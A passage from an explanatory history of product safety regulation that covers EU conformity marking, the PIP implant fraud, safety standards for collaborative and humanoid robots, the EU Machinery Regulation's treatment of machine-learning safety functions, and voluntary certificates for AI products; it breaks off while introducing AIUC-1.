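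They also found that rotation of the head caused more than 60 per cent of the moderate and severe head injuries. The most widely used measure of head injury covered only straight-line movement. Helmet makers could therefore have met a limit based on that measure without doing much to reduce rotation, the most common cause of serious head injury.

Newer tests are harder. SHARP, the British government's helmet rating scheme, tests helmets in impacts at 8.5 metres per second, compared with 7.5 under Regulation 22.05 and 8.2 under its successor, 22.06. Impact energy rises with the square of the speed, so an impact at 8.5 has about 28 per cent more energy than one at 7.5. Most helmets sold in Britain now follow the United Nations rules, and SHARP's *Why do I need a motorcycle helmet* tells buyers not to treat a missing Kitemark as a sign of an inferior or illegal helmet.

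### The New Approach of 1985

By the 1980s each European country had its own technical rules, and a product that was legal in one could need changes or new tests before a shop could sell it in another. The European Community first tried to fix this by writing detailed requirements into law, one product at a time. Governments had to agree on every detail, so the work was very slow.

The Council of the European Communities' *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985* (1985) adopted a different method, the New Approach. CEN's *The 'New Approach'* explains that the law would set only essential requirements, such as those for safety. The law preferably states them as performance requirements. CEN, whose members are national bodies such as BSI, is one of the European standards bodies that write the technical detail.

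Suppose the law requires a machine's guards to keep people away from dangerous moving parts. A committee writes a standard that gives the largest safe opening in a guard at each distance from the danger. This becomes a harmonised standard once the European Commission accepts it and publishes a reference to it. If a manufacturer follows the standard, the authorities must presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers, a rule called the presumption of conformity.

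The standard remains voluntary. A manufacturer with a better idea can ignore it, but then has to show by other means that the guard is safe enough. Most manufacturers have little reason to take on that work, so a harmonised standard can have nearly the force of law. The presumption isn't final, because the authorities can still act against a dangerous product, and a government can challenge a standard that it thinks falls short.

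This arrangement avoids some of the trouble OSHA had with its outdated power press rule, because the committee can revise the details and the Commission can publish the new reference without a change in the law. But legislators leave some difficult judgements about acceptable risk to committees on which manufacturers are well represented. The presumption is also only as reliable as the standard it rests on, and the helmet research shows that a standard can miss an important cause of injury.

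### What the CE mark means

A manufacturer puts the CE mark on a product to declare that it meets the EU laws that apply to it. Most products don't need approval from anyone else. The manufacturer works out which laws apply, assesses the risks, runs or commissions any tests, keeps a technical file and signs a declaration of conformity. The authorities can ask for the file later, just as the FDA can check the basis for a microwave oven maker's declaration.

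BSI tells manufacturers of electrical accessories that the CE mark shows a product meets minimum legal requirements, but doesn't necessarily cover production methods and quality control. It offers the Kitemark to buyers who want "something more". BSI gains from saying this, but the contrast is fair because a Kitemark licence involves an outside certifier, who may inspect the factory and even its subcontractors.

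EU law requires a notified body, a third party authorised by a member state, to assess riskier products. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body.

### Presses and chainsaws under the Machinery Directive

The Machinery Directive of 2006 applies this system to machines. Its Annex IV lists the types that legislators thought especially dangerous, including portable chainsaws for cutting wood. It also lists presses for working cold metal that workers load or unload by hand, if the moving parts can travel more than 6 mm and faster than 30 mm per second. The list includes devices that detect people, such as the light curtains on power presses.

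The maker of a machine on this list, such as a chainsaw, can assess it without a notified body and sign the declaration if the maker fully follows a harmonised standard that covers all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, a notified body must either examine a sample machine and its technical file or approve and audit the maker's quality system. Makers of machines that aren't on the list can assess them without a notified body, whether or not they follow a standard.

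This is a sensible way to use scarce inspectors, because it sends them to dangerous machines with unfamiliar designs. It also gives manufacturers a strong reason to follow the standard, since this saves them the cost and delay of outside approval. But a careless or dishonest manufacturer can claim to have followed the standard, and nobody outside the company may check until after an accident. The new Machinery Regulation, due to replace the directive in January 2027, makes outside assessment compulsory for a few types of machine, including some that use machine learning.

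### BSI's several jobs

BSI publishes standards, sells the Kitemark, certifies companies' management systems and runs a notified body. Since Britain left the EU, BSI has done its notified-body work for the EU market through a Dutch subsidiary.

BSI's certification business grew partly out of its own standards. In 1979 BSI published BS 5750, a standard for quality management that led to the ISO 9000 series. Companies around the world then wanted certificates, and BSI bought competing certifiers to meet the demand. In 2002 it acquired KPMG's ISO certification business in the United States and Canada. BSI says this made it the largest assessor of management systems in North America. It has since bought firms that sell training, software and advice on safety and security.

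BSI is open to criticism because it can profit from the standards it publishes. A new standard can create a market for certificates, and BSI sells both, so it has a reason to favour standards that need a lot of auditing. A company that buys advice from one part of BSI might also expect more lenient treatment from another. UL faces a similar conflict, but it has put standards and testing into separate organisations, while BSI keeps them in one group.

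Several safeguards limit the problem. Outside experts write the standards, and BSI counted more than 10,000 of these experts on 1,200 committees. Competing certifiers can assess products and companies against British Standards, so BSI has a monopoly only on its own mark. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service checks BSI's certification work, and international rules restrict certifiers from certifying organisations they have recently advised. BSI also has no shareholders, although it still needs income from customers.

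These rules deal better with open conflicts of interest than with a notified body's ordinary wish to keep its clients. A body that often turns customers down, or visits their factories unannounced, may lose them to a less strict competitor.

BSI also relies on public trust, and buyers seldom have the means to check whether that trust is justified. In a 2015 BSI survey of 1,000 British adults, almost two-thirds thought the Kitemark indicated quality, though few of them could have known how often BSI visits a factory.

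### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold silicone breast implants with a CE mark. EU law treated breast implants as high-risk medical devices, so PIP needed a notified body and hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier.

TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's quality system and reviewed the implants' design documents. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, and told PIP in advance each time. It did not test finished implants or inspect PIP's business records.

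The approved design used a medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone. Before the auditors arrived, staff hid the industrial materials and prepared records that showed only the approved gel. The auditors were checking whether PIP had an adequate system for making the approved implant, and the records indicated that it did.

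French health inspectors discovered the industrial silicone in 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

The manufacturer was insolvent, so patients sued the certifier. One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017). Schmitt argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the unapproved silicone if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Two German courts rejected the claim, and a third asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required of a notified body (CMS).

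The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records, but that if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps needed to meet their obligations. Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that the court also confirmed that the notified body's role was to protect the people who used the devices, but left national courts to decide whether it owed them damages. Taylor Wessing (2017) warned that this could increase uncertainty, because each country has its own rules on fault.

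The judges may well have read the law correctly, but it was a poor law for catching fraud because it required a closer look only when something seemed wrong, and competent fraudsters hide the signs.

National courts reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's appeal in June 2017, but held in a separate PIP case in 2020 that patients could in principle claim damages from a negligent notified body. In France, a court in Toulon ordered TÜV Rheinland in January 2017 to pay €60 million to about 20,000 women, and the Paris appeal court found it negligent in a related case in 2021. TÜV Rheinland maintained that it had followed the rules and that PIP had deceived it too.

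Like PIP, Federal Pacific deceived its certifier, UL, for years despite factory inspections. But UL normally visits even an extension cord factory several times a year, mostly unannounced. PIP, which made medical implants, had eight visits in a decade, all by appointment.

### How the EU changed the rules

In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits to manufacturers of medical devices. The EU's new Medical Device Regulation followed in April 2017. *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017) describes the regulation as heavily influenced by the case. It required notified bodies to audit manufacturers at least once a year, to arrive unannounced at least once every five years, and to test samples from production or the market. It also gave national authorities and the Commission closer control over notified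 bodies.

Testing samples is probably the most useful change against a fraud like PIP's, because a laboratory can analyse the gel in an implant from a hospital's stock even if the manufacturer has hidden drums and rewritten records. Surprise visits should help too, though one every five years is infrequent. The manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body, so the commercial pressure of PIP's day remains.

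### CE and UKCA marks in Britain

After leaving the EU, Britain created its own mark, UKCA (UK Conformity Assessed), and planned to stop accepting the CE mark for most goods. But regulations that took effect on 1 October 2024 let manufacturers keep using either mark in Great Britain (UKAS's *Updated guidance on UKCA and CE mark recognition now available*). The government's guide to *CE marking* lists 21 sets of product regulations to which this applies. Northern Ireland has separate rules, which generally follow the EU's.

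A manufacturer that follows a European harmonised standard and uses the CE mark can sell in Great Britain because the product meets EU requirements, but it doesn't get a presumption of conformity with British requirements. According to *Using harmonised standards to place CE marked products on the market*, that presumption applies only to products that carry the UKCA mark and follow a standard designated by the British government.

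The EU doesn't accept the UKCA mark in place of CE, so CE is usually simpler for a company that sells in both the EU and Great Britain. This could change for particular products if Britain sets different requirements. *Fast-Track UKCA* (2026), government guidance published in March, gives the example of a product covered by four sets of regulations, one of which has new British requirements. The manufacturer could meet the British requirements for that one and the EU requirements for the other three, then apply the UKCA mark. It could no longer sell the product in Great Britain with the CE mark alone.

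## Robots that work near people

Factories traditionally made industrial robots safe by fencing them off. A robot arm can swing a heavy part at several metres per second, and it follows its program even if somebody is in the way. In January 1979 a robot killed Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan, after he climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts. A fence with an interlocked gate stops the robot before anyone can get that close.

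Safety fences around robots take up floor space and rule out jobs in which a person and a robot handle the same part. A robot that cleans a hospital corridor can't work behind one. Without a fence, somebody has to decide how close the robot may come to people, how hard it may hit them, and how reliable the electronics that enforce those limits must be.

### The standards for factory robots

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 is for the robot's manufacturer, and Part 2 is for the system integrator, the company that fits the arm with a gripper or tool and builds it into a production line. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, the United States and Canada adopt the international text in their own standards, R15.06 and CSA Z434. In Europe, a manufacturer that followed the 2011 edition was presumed to conform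 to the Machinery Directive, as the Belgian research centre Sirris notes.

ISO published new editions of both parts in 2025. Part 1 grew from 50 to 95 pages and Part 2 from 72 to 223, according to Rocking Robots' *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard*, which also reports that the American version has been published.

Much of the added text states outright what the old edition only implied. The 2011 edition left manufacturers and integrators to work out some of the required safety functions, so two companies could both claim compliance but provide different safety functions. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, which gives a robot maker's view of the revision, argues that clearer requirements make it possible to compare products. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* explains that the new Part 1 also covers cybersecurity where it affects safety, because an intruder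 who can change a robot's speed limit can injure someone.

The old edition applied the same requirements to every industrial robot, whatever its size. The new edition has a separate class for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard and lets them use less reliable controls. IBF Solutions, which sells machinery-safety software, expects the vast majority of robots to fall into the stricter class.

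The new editions also absorbed ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 document on robots that share space with people, and dropped the term "collaborative robot". According to the component maker IDEC, the standard now refers to a "collaborative application", meaning the whole job the robot does. This change is sensible because a slow, padded arm may be safe carrying a cardboard box but dangerous carrying a knife, so a factory can't determine from a certificate for the arm alone whether it may remove the fence.

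### Four ways to share the work

The 2011 standard and ISO/TS 15066 set out four methods for letting people near a working robot. An integrator can combine them in one installation.

In a monitored stop, the robot stands still while a person is in the shared area and resumes when the person leaves. Its motors can stay powered, which avoids restarting it each time, but a safety controller cuts the power if the arm moves. This suits jobs such as loading a part into the robot's gripper.

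In hand guiding, a person moves the robot's arm using a handle near the tool. The robot moves only while the person holds down an enabling switch, and its speed is limited. A worker might use this to position a heavy windscreen that the robot is carrying.

In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how far away people are. The robot slows down as someone approaches and stops before they can touch it. A light curtain on a power press works on the same principle, but here the required distance changes with the robot's speed.

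Power and force limiting allows a robot to touch people, but only gently. The manufacturer can use light, rounded arms and low speeds, and the robot stops when it senses a collision. ISO/TS 15066 gave limits for different parts of the body, based partly on experiments at the University of Mainz in which researchers pressed a device against 100 volunteers until it hurt. The limit is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kg, for a hand trapped against a surface, and 65 newtons for the face.

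Limits based on pain leave some margin before injury, so they are fairly cautious for healthy adults like the volunteers tested. They may be a poor guide to what a toddler or a frail hospital patient can withstand. A force of 140 newtons also hurts more through the corner of a metal bracket than through a flat, palm-sized pad, so integrators have to check pressure as well as force.

### How far away a person has to be

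In speed and separation monitoring, the robot must be able to stop before a person reaches it. The minimum distance between them is the sum of how far the person and the robot can each travel before the robot stops, how far the person's arm can reach past the point where the sensor detects the body, and the measurement errors.

Suppose a laser scanner near the floor detects a person's legs while a robot is moving towards the person at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then takes 0.3 seconds to stop. If the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the speed OSHA assumes for a hand at a power press, they cover 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres in that time. The robot covers 0.10 metres before it starts to brake and, if it slows steadily, another 0.15 metres while braking.

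The table compares this with the same robot at half the speed, when it needs only 0.15 seconds to stop:

| Part of the distance | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks towards the robot | 0.64 m | 0.40 m |
| Robot moves before braking | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
| Robot moves while braking | 0.15 m | 0.04 m |
| Arm reaches ahead of the legs | 0.85 m | 0.85 m |
| Allowance for measurement errors | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
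| Total | 1.84 m | 1.44 m |

Halving the robot's speed reduces the distance by only 40 centimetres, because most of the distance allows for the person's movement and reach. A sensor that tracked hands as well as legs could remove much of the 0.85 metres, which is one reason manufacturers want to use cameras and machine learning to detect people. The calculated distance could be too short if the person runs, covering more than 1.6 metres in a second, or if a heavy load makes the robot take longer to stop.

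### How reliable the safety functions have to be

The calculation is useless if the scanner fails and nobody notices. Machine designers grade a safety function, such as "stop when somebody comes within 1.84 metres", by its performance level. The levels come from another standard, ISO 13849-1, and run from a to e. Each one corresponds to a range for the average chance, per hour, that the function fails in a dangerous way:

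| Performance level | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |

A designer picks the level by asking how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it, and whether they could get out of the way. If the hazard could cause serious injury and workers are often exposed to it but can usually avoid it, the function needs level d. If they can't avoid it, the function needs level e.

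The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 normally required level d for a robot's safety functions, and a design in which no single fault disables the protection. The 2025 edition usually requires only level b for very weak robots, IBF Solutions reports.

A fleet of 1,000 robots that each run for 5,000 hours a year would run for 5 million hours in total. At the weakest end of level d, each safety function would fail dangerously about five times a year across the fleet. A failure would injure someone only if they were in the robot's way before anyone found the fault. Even the best end of level e is ten times less strict than the one-in-a-billion guideline for catastrophic failures in airliners, which seems reasonable for a machine that can usually stop safely and endangers only the people beside it.

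### Why the safety controller stays separate

Many new robots use neural networks to recognise objects and decide how to move. Engineers can't calculate a failure rate for a trained network the way they can for a relay or a sensor, which is also a problem in aviation. Developers also retrain their networks often, and they would have to redo a safety case for the whole program after every update.

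Designers therefore usually keep a small, conventional safety controller separate from the learned software. The software generates movement commands, while the controller independently measures the robot's speed, force and position and stops the motors if any of them exceeds a fixed limit. Two processors typically run these checks and compare results, so that a fault in one produces a mismatch. Whatever commands the software generates, the arm can't move faster than the controller allows. The developer can also update the software without changing the controller, which an outside laboratory has examined.

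Like run-time assurance in aircraft, this works well for hazards that a few measurements can capture, but not when the danger depends on what is happening around the robot. A controller that limits speed and force won't stop a robot from putting a pan of boiling water where a child can reach it if each movement is slow and gentle. The same applies to a robot that mistakes a bottle of bleach for water. As robots take on more varied jobs, a larger share of the risk will probably come from such mistakes.

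### What the injury records show

The evidence on injuries comes mostly from robots behind fences. Larry Layne, a researcher at NIOSH, found 41 robot-related deaths in American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. More than three-quarters of them happened when a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, and many of the workers were doing maintenance. Fences can't protect people while they are inside clearing jams and repairing equipment.

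A later study by Sanders and colleagues reviewed the severe injuries that employers reported to OSHA from 2015 to 2022 and found 77 accidents involving robots, with 93 injuries. Stationary robots accounted for 54 of the accidents and mobile robots for the other 23. By comparison, employers reported 384 amputations on mechanical power presses in six years.

That comparison makes robots look somewhat safer than they are, because OSHA's severe-injury data leave out minor injuries and many self-employed people, and the studies counted accidents without showing how many hours people spent near the robots. The studies suggest that a collaborative method that covers only normal production would miss many of the most serious accidents. They offer little evidence about humanoids, which factories had barely started to use.

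### Robots for hospitals, shops and homes

In a factory, an employer can train the workers and keep visitors out, but a service robot may work near people of any age who have never seen one. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, dealt with this problem for personal care robots. It covered mobile servants that fetch and carry, devices that people wear to help them move, and machines that carry a person.

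UL 3300 is a UL standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots, including consumer robots. It covers the electrical and fire hazards that UL has tested for since the 1890s, as well as hazards from movement, such as a robot tipping over or running into someone.

The boundary between factory and service robots is becoming less useful as the same machine is sold for both uses. ISO 25874, a standard for the safety requirements common to both types, was still a working draft in June 2026. In that draft, ISO describes industrial robots as those used in a workplace that excludes or restricts the public, and service robots as those that may be used with people of any age or ability.

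### When cutting the power makes a robot fall

Almost every machine in this history can be made safe by stopping it. A microwave oven with no power emits no radiation, and a press with its brake on can't crush a hand. But a humanoid robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. An ordinary emergency stop cuts power to the motors, so the robot falls over and may hit the person who pressed the button.

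As a rough estimate, if a rigid robot 1.7 metres tall tips over around its feet like a uniform pole, its head is moving at about 4.5 metres per second when it has dropped to a height of 1 metre, roughly that of a small child's head. At the floor, the robot's head reaches about 7 metres per second, close to the 7.5 at which laboratories test motorcycle helmets. A real robot bends and may catch itself, so it could land more gently, but it also weighs tens of kilograms.

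A monitored stop doesn't solve this either, because a balancing robot has to keep making small movements to stay upright. Speed and separation monitoring could work if the distance allowed for a fall. Adding the robot's height to the 1.84 metres in the earlier example would give about 3.5 metres, which would make it hard to work side by side. The robot could instead crouch or sit before it cuts the power, but the emergency stop would then depend on the balance software working for another second or two, perhaps during the fault that made somebody press the button.

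The engineering society IEEE (2025) concluded in a report on humanoids that most robot standards were written for machines that are fixed in place or stable when standing still. According to the proposal for a new ISO standard, no existing standard fully covered balancing robots in factories. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around, ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks but excludes machines that actively balance, and ISO 13482 leaves out industrial sites. Companies were already using balancing robots when ISO received the proposal.

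The new standard, ISO 25785-1, applies to industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, whether they move on legs, wheels or something else, and however many arms they have. Work on it began in July 2025 with a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*. Novanta, which is taking part in the working group, says the central question is how to design safety systems for machines that can lose their stability. In June 2026 ISO listed the document as a committee draft, an early stage at which experts can still change its main requirements. On the original timetable, it would come out around mid-2028.

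The ISO standard was still a draft in late 2026, so no manufacturer can have had a humanoid certified to the finished version. A humanoid can still carry genuine certificates or marks. A laboratory may have tested its battery, charger or radio, and the manufacturer may have declared that the whole robot meets EU law. A buyer who sees the word "certified" should ask which standard it refers to, since a battery certificate doesn't cover what happens when the robot loses its balance. The ISO draft covers only industrial sites, so it wouldn't be enough for a humanoid sold to families.

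### The Figure AI lawsuit

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian developer of general-purpose humanoids, sued the company in federal court on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that Figure rejected several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to get a robot to market quickly, and that it dismissed him days after he raised concerns with executives.

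*Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI* (Ngo, 2025) reports Gruendel's claim that he warned Figure its robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull". He also alleges that Figure showed investors a product safety plan, then changed it dramatically in the month the funding round closed. That round valued the company at $39 billion two months before he sued.

Figure denies Gruendel's claims. According to dev.ua, a spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed him for poor performance and would disprove his claims in court.

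A complaint gives only one side's account, and outsiders can't tell from these statements why Figure fired him. The claim that the robot could fracture a skull is easier to settle, because a laboratory could measure how hard the robot hits. Even if that claim is true, it doesn't show that the robot was unsafe in use. Many ordinary factory robots could also fracture a skull, and a fence or safety controller is there to prevent it. The robot's safety depended on whether Figure had an equally reliable safeguard in place, and companies, courts and investors don't yet have a published standard for humanoids that specifies how reliable it should be.

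Boeing's authorised representatives were in a similar position, since they also depended on the company whose aircraft they were checking. But they worked under a regulator that had to approve the aircraft. In the United States, no agency has to approve a humanoid robot before a company sells it, so a safety manager whose employer disagrees may have only the courts to turn to.

### What the EU will require from January 2027

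The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Machines placed on the market under the old directive before then can stay on sale.

Most robots will still need no outside approval, because industrial robots are not on the regulation's list of high-risk machines. The list has two entries for machine learning. The first covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. The second covers such systems when they are built into a machine, but not the rest of the machine. A notified body must assess these systems even if the manufacturer has followed a harmonised standard in full. But manufacturers of chainsaws and hand-fed presses can still skip the outside check if they follow a suitable standard.

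In a robot cell, for example, a conventional laser scanner that stops the arm when someone approaches would count as a device for detecting people, so its manufacturer could assess it without a notified body if it fully followed a suitable standard. If a camera with a learning system did the same job, a notified body would have to assess it. A neural network that only chose which box to pick up would fall outside the rule, as long as a conventional controller kept people safe. This gives designers a reason to use a separate safety controller, as many already do.

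According to the preamble, learned safety functions are treated differently because they depend on data, are opaque, and act with some autonomy, which may make harm both more likely and more serious. These reasons are sound, though a manufacturer that skilfully combines learning with conventional checks could make a safer product than one that uses an old scanner badly.

Humanoid robots may be harder to fit into this scheme. Many developers train the software for walking and balance by trial and reward. If a robot can stop safely only by using that software to sit down, the software arguably performs a safety function, and the manufacturer might no longer be able to keep machine learning out of the safety system. Whether the rule applies would depend partly on what "self-evolving" means.

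### Does a frozen network count as self-evolving?

The regulation doesn't define the term. Most networks in products stop learning before the product is sold, and their weights stay fixed until the developer issues an update. The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that these frozen networks also count, because their behaviour came from learning and they can respond to situations nobody programmed them for. On this reading, almost any safety function based on machine learning would need a notified body.

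Intertek sells assessments of AI and machinery, so it would gain from a broad definition. The preamble partly supports a narrower one. It exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and that only carries out certain automated functions, and a frozen network can't learn anything new. However, the European Union's reasons for outside assessment apply to frozen networks too, since fixing the weights doesn't make a network easier to understand.

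The broad reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule, although the narrow one seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the words. Until the Commission or a court decides between them, a cautious manufacturer will either go to a notified body or avoid using machine learning in its safety functions.

### Stopping, recording and explaining

The regulation's essential requirements also apply to machines that need no outside assessment. A machine that changes its own behaviour must not go beyond its defined task and movement space. It must record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year, so that authorities can check whether it complied. Operators and the machine itself must not be able to change its settings in ways that could be dangerous, even while it is learning. Where relevant, the machine must communicate what it is about to do, and why, in a way its operators can understand.

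The stopping rules leave some room for balancing robots. A loss of power must not create a hazard, and the machine must be stable enough not to fall over. Under a strict reading, a robot that collapses when its battery fails breaks both rules. But the European Union accepts that existing technology can't always meet every objective, in which case the manufacturer must come as close as possible to meeting them. An emergency stop must work without creating additional risks and may trigger protective movements where necessary, which could include crouching. A machine doesn't need an emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk.

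These are performance requirements without numerical limits. A good harmonised standard would turn "without creating additional risks" into limits a laboratory could test, such as how fast a robot may descend or how far from its feet any part of it may land.

### Amendments, but no delay

A *Joint industry position* urged the European Commission to postpone the compulsory assessment of learned safety functions by at least 24 months. The EU changed the regulation in July 2026, but did not change that requirement or the starting date. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists every change up to 27 July, and only a correction from 2023 affects the starting date, moving it from 14 to 20 January 2027.

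The July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), deals with overlap between the machinery rules and the EU's AI Act. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems would have applied directly to some machines. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028 (*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*). Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that the amendment's effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

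From January 2027, notified bodies will have to assess learned safety functions before the detailed AI requirements are in place. The supporting standards are also late. According to the *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), from a meeting of the Commission's machinery experts, the first decision listing harmonised standards under the regulation was still to come, although the Commission called it a priority.

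Notified bodies may not have many products to assess. The British government expects relatively few machines to count as high-risk for now, according to the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). No American laboratory ever offered to validate light curtains that started power presses, partly because the market was small and there was no agreed test. Notified bodies are better placed, because they already assess other machines and don't have to certify by law that no single part can ever fail. Manufacturers can also use a conventional safety function instead of a learned one, whereas press owners had no such alternative. If notified bodies are slow or expensive, robots with learned safety functions may stay off the European market for a while, including some that would have protected people better than a scanner.

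## Safety certificates for AI products

Most safety certificates that companies now buy for AI products are voluntary. In August 2026 the AI coding tool Cursor listed two such certificates, one for ISO/IEC 42001 and one for AIUC-1, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how a company manages its AI work. AIUC-1 covers a single AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself using tools such as email or payment software. It comes from an American startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. UL 3115 covers products that contain AI.

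| | ISO/IEC 42001 | UL 3115 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the certificate covers | A company's management system | One version of a product, for a stated use | A named AI agent |
| What the assessor examines | Policies, records and whether staff follow them | Mainly documents about how the company built and controls the product | Policies, code, settings and logs, plus the results of attacks on the agent |
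| What counts as a pass | The auditor finds no serious gap left uncorrected | UL finds that the product meets the requirements UL chose | The auditor finds that the agent conforms, and AIUC accepts the report |
| How long it lasts | Three years | Three years | One year |
| What leads to a recheck | A yearly audit | A yearly check, or a change that UL thinks matters | Tests at least every three months and a yearly audit |

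### A certificate for the company

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit has two stages, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. The auditor first reviews the management system's documents and design, then checks whether the system works in practice. At a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, the auditor might ask who approved the software, how the company assessed the risk of bias and what it did about complaints. The auditor doesn't have to test the software on sample applications to see whom it rejects.

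A certified company can therefore still sell a bad product, as the implant maker PIP did while auditors approved its quality system.

ISO/IEC 42001 has the best outside supervision of the three schemes. Accreditors in the United States, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have approved BSI to certify companies to it, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. But the American accreditor approved its first certifier for the standard only in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an audit firm approved the following May.

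### UL writes the requirements for UL 3115

UL published UL 3115 on 31 October 2025 as an Outline of Investigation, which SecurityInfoWatch's *UL Solutions Unveils New Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* (2025) describes as a framework for products that established standards don't yet cover. UL wrote the outline itself, so it is not a consensus standard. It covers qualities including robustness, reliability, transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and security.

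In an interview titled *Building Trust in AI* (UL Solutions, 2026), the company's chief scientist, Robert Slone, said that UL can update an outline quickly and that something like UL 3115 may eventually become a UL Standard. Speed is an advantage because a committee could spend years agreeing on requirements for products that have changed by the time it votes. But UL relied on an in-house document for woodstoves for decades, so this kind of temporary arrangement can last a long time.

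Slone also said that UL currently delivers the service "entirely through document review", although later in the interview he said that UL tests how a system responds under different conditions. The first statement is more specific and probably describes the present service better. If so, UL can confirm that a company planned for a failure but not that the plan works, and these products get less testing from UL than electrical switches did a century ago.

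The first two certificates came in March 2026. One went to Qcells for an AI agent that forecasts energy supply and demand at data centres and advises the operators. The other went to Omniconn for a platform that monitors and controls equipment in buildings. UL Solutions (2026) said its assessments had confirmed that the systems were robust and reliable, but it published no test results with the announcement.

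Under the contract for the service, UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2026), UL alone decides which requirements apply to a product, and it may write new ones if none exist. Two products with UL's AI safety certificate may therefore have met different requirements. To find out which criteria UL used, buyers can ask for the assessment report, which must state them.

Under the contract, a certificate for a piece of software doesn't extend to a larger product that contains it, so a robot maker can't certify a robot by buying certified vision software. The customer must tell UL about complaints and hazards, and UL may inspect the customer's premises unannounced. If UL makes a mistake, it owes the customer no more than the fees the customer paid. A wrong decision would therefore cost UL little under the contract, though it could lose much more if buyers stopped trusting its mark.

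### UL 4600 asks for an argument

In 2020, UL also published the first edition of UL 4600, a consensus standard for autonomous vehicles and similar machines. It requires the developer to write a safety case rather than pass a fixed driving test. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a particular use.

A developer might claim that its driverless taxi is safe enough to carry passengers in one city at up to 40 miles per hour. To support this, it would have to argue that the taxi detects pedestrians reliably, can stop safely if a sensor fails, and recognises weather it can't handle. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, such as track tests, simulations or records from the road. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes that the argument must address, and someone independent of the developers then looks for gaps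 in the argument.

This approach suits driverless vehicles because there is no agreed test of whether one is safe. Counting deaths takes too long. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles of driving, so to show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless car does no worse, a fleet would have to cover roughly 250 million miles without a death. A large fleet could eventually drive that far, but the developer would probably have changed the software many times by then.

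A safety case lets the developer combine several kinds of weaker evidence and shows the assumptions behind the argument. UL 4600 calls for the developer to keep measuring whether those assumptions hold on the road. If the case assumes that the taxi brakes hard for no reason less than once in 10,000 miles, and the fleet does so once in 2,000 miles, the developer has to revisit the argument even if nobody has been hurt.

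The weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes it and wants it to succeed. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the aircraft's long service record meant it was safe. Because a safety case has no pass mark, much depends on whether the assessor is able and willing to find what the developer left out.

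### AIUC-1 and the return of the insurer

AIUC has revived the idea behind the original Underwriters Laboratories, that insurers have good reason to measure the hazards they cover. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had raised $15 million to build insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society.

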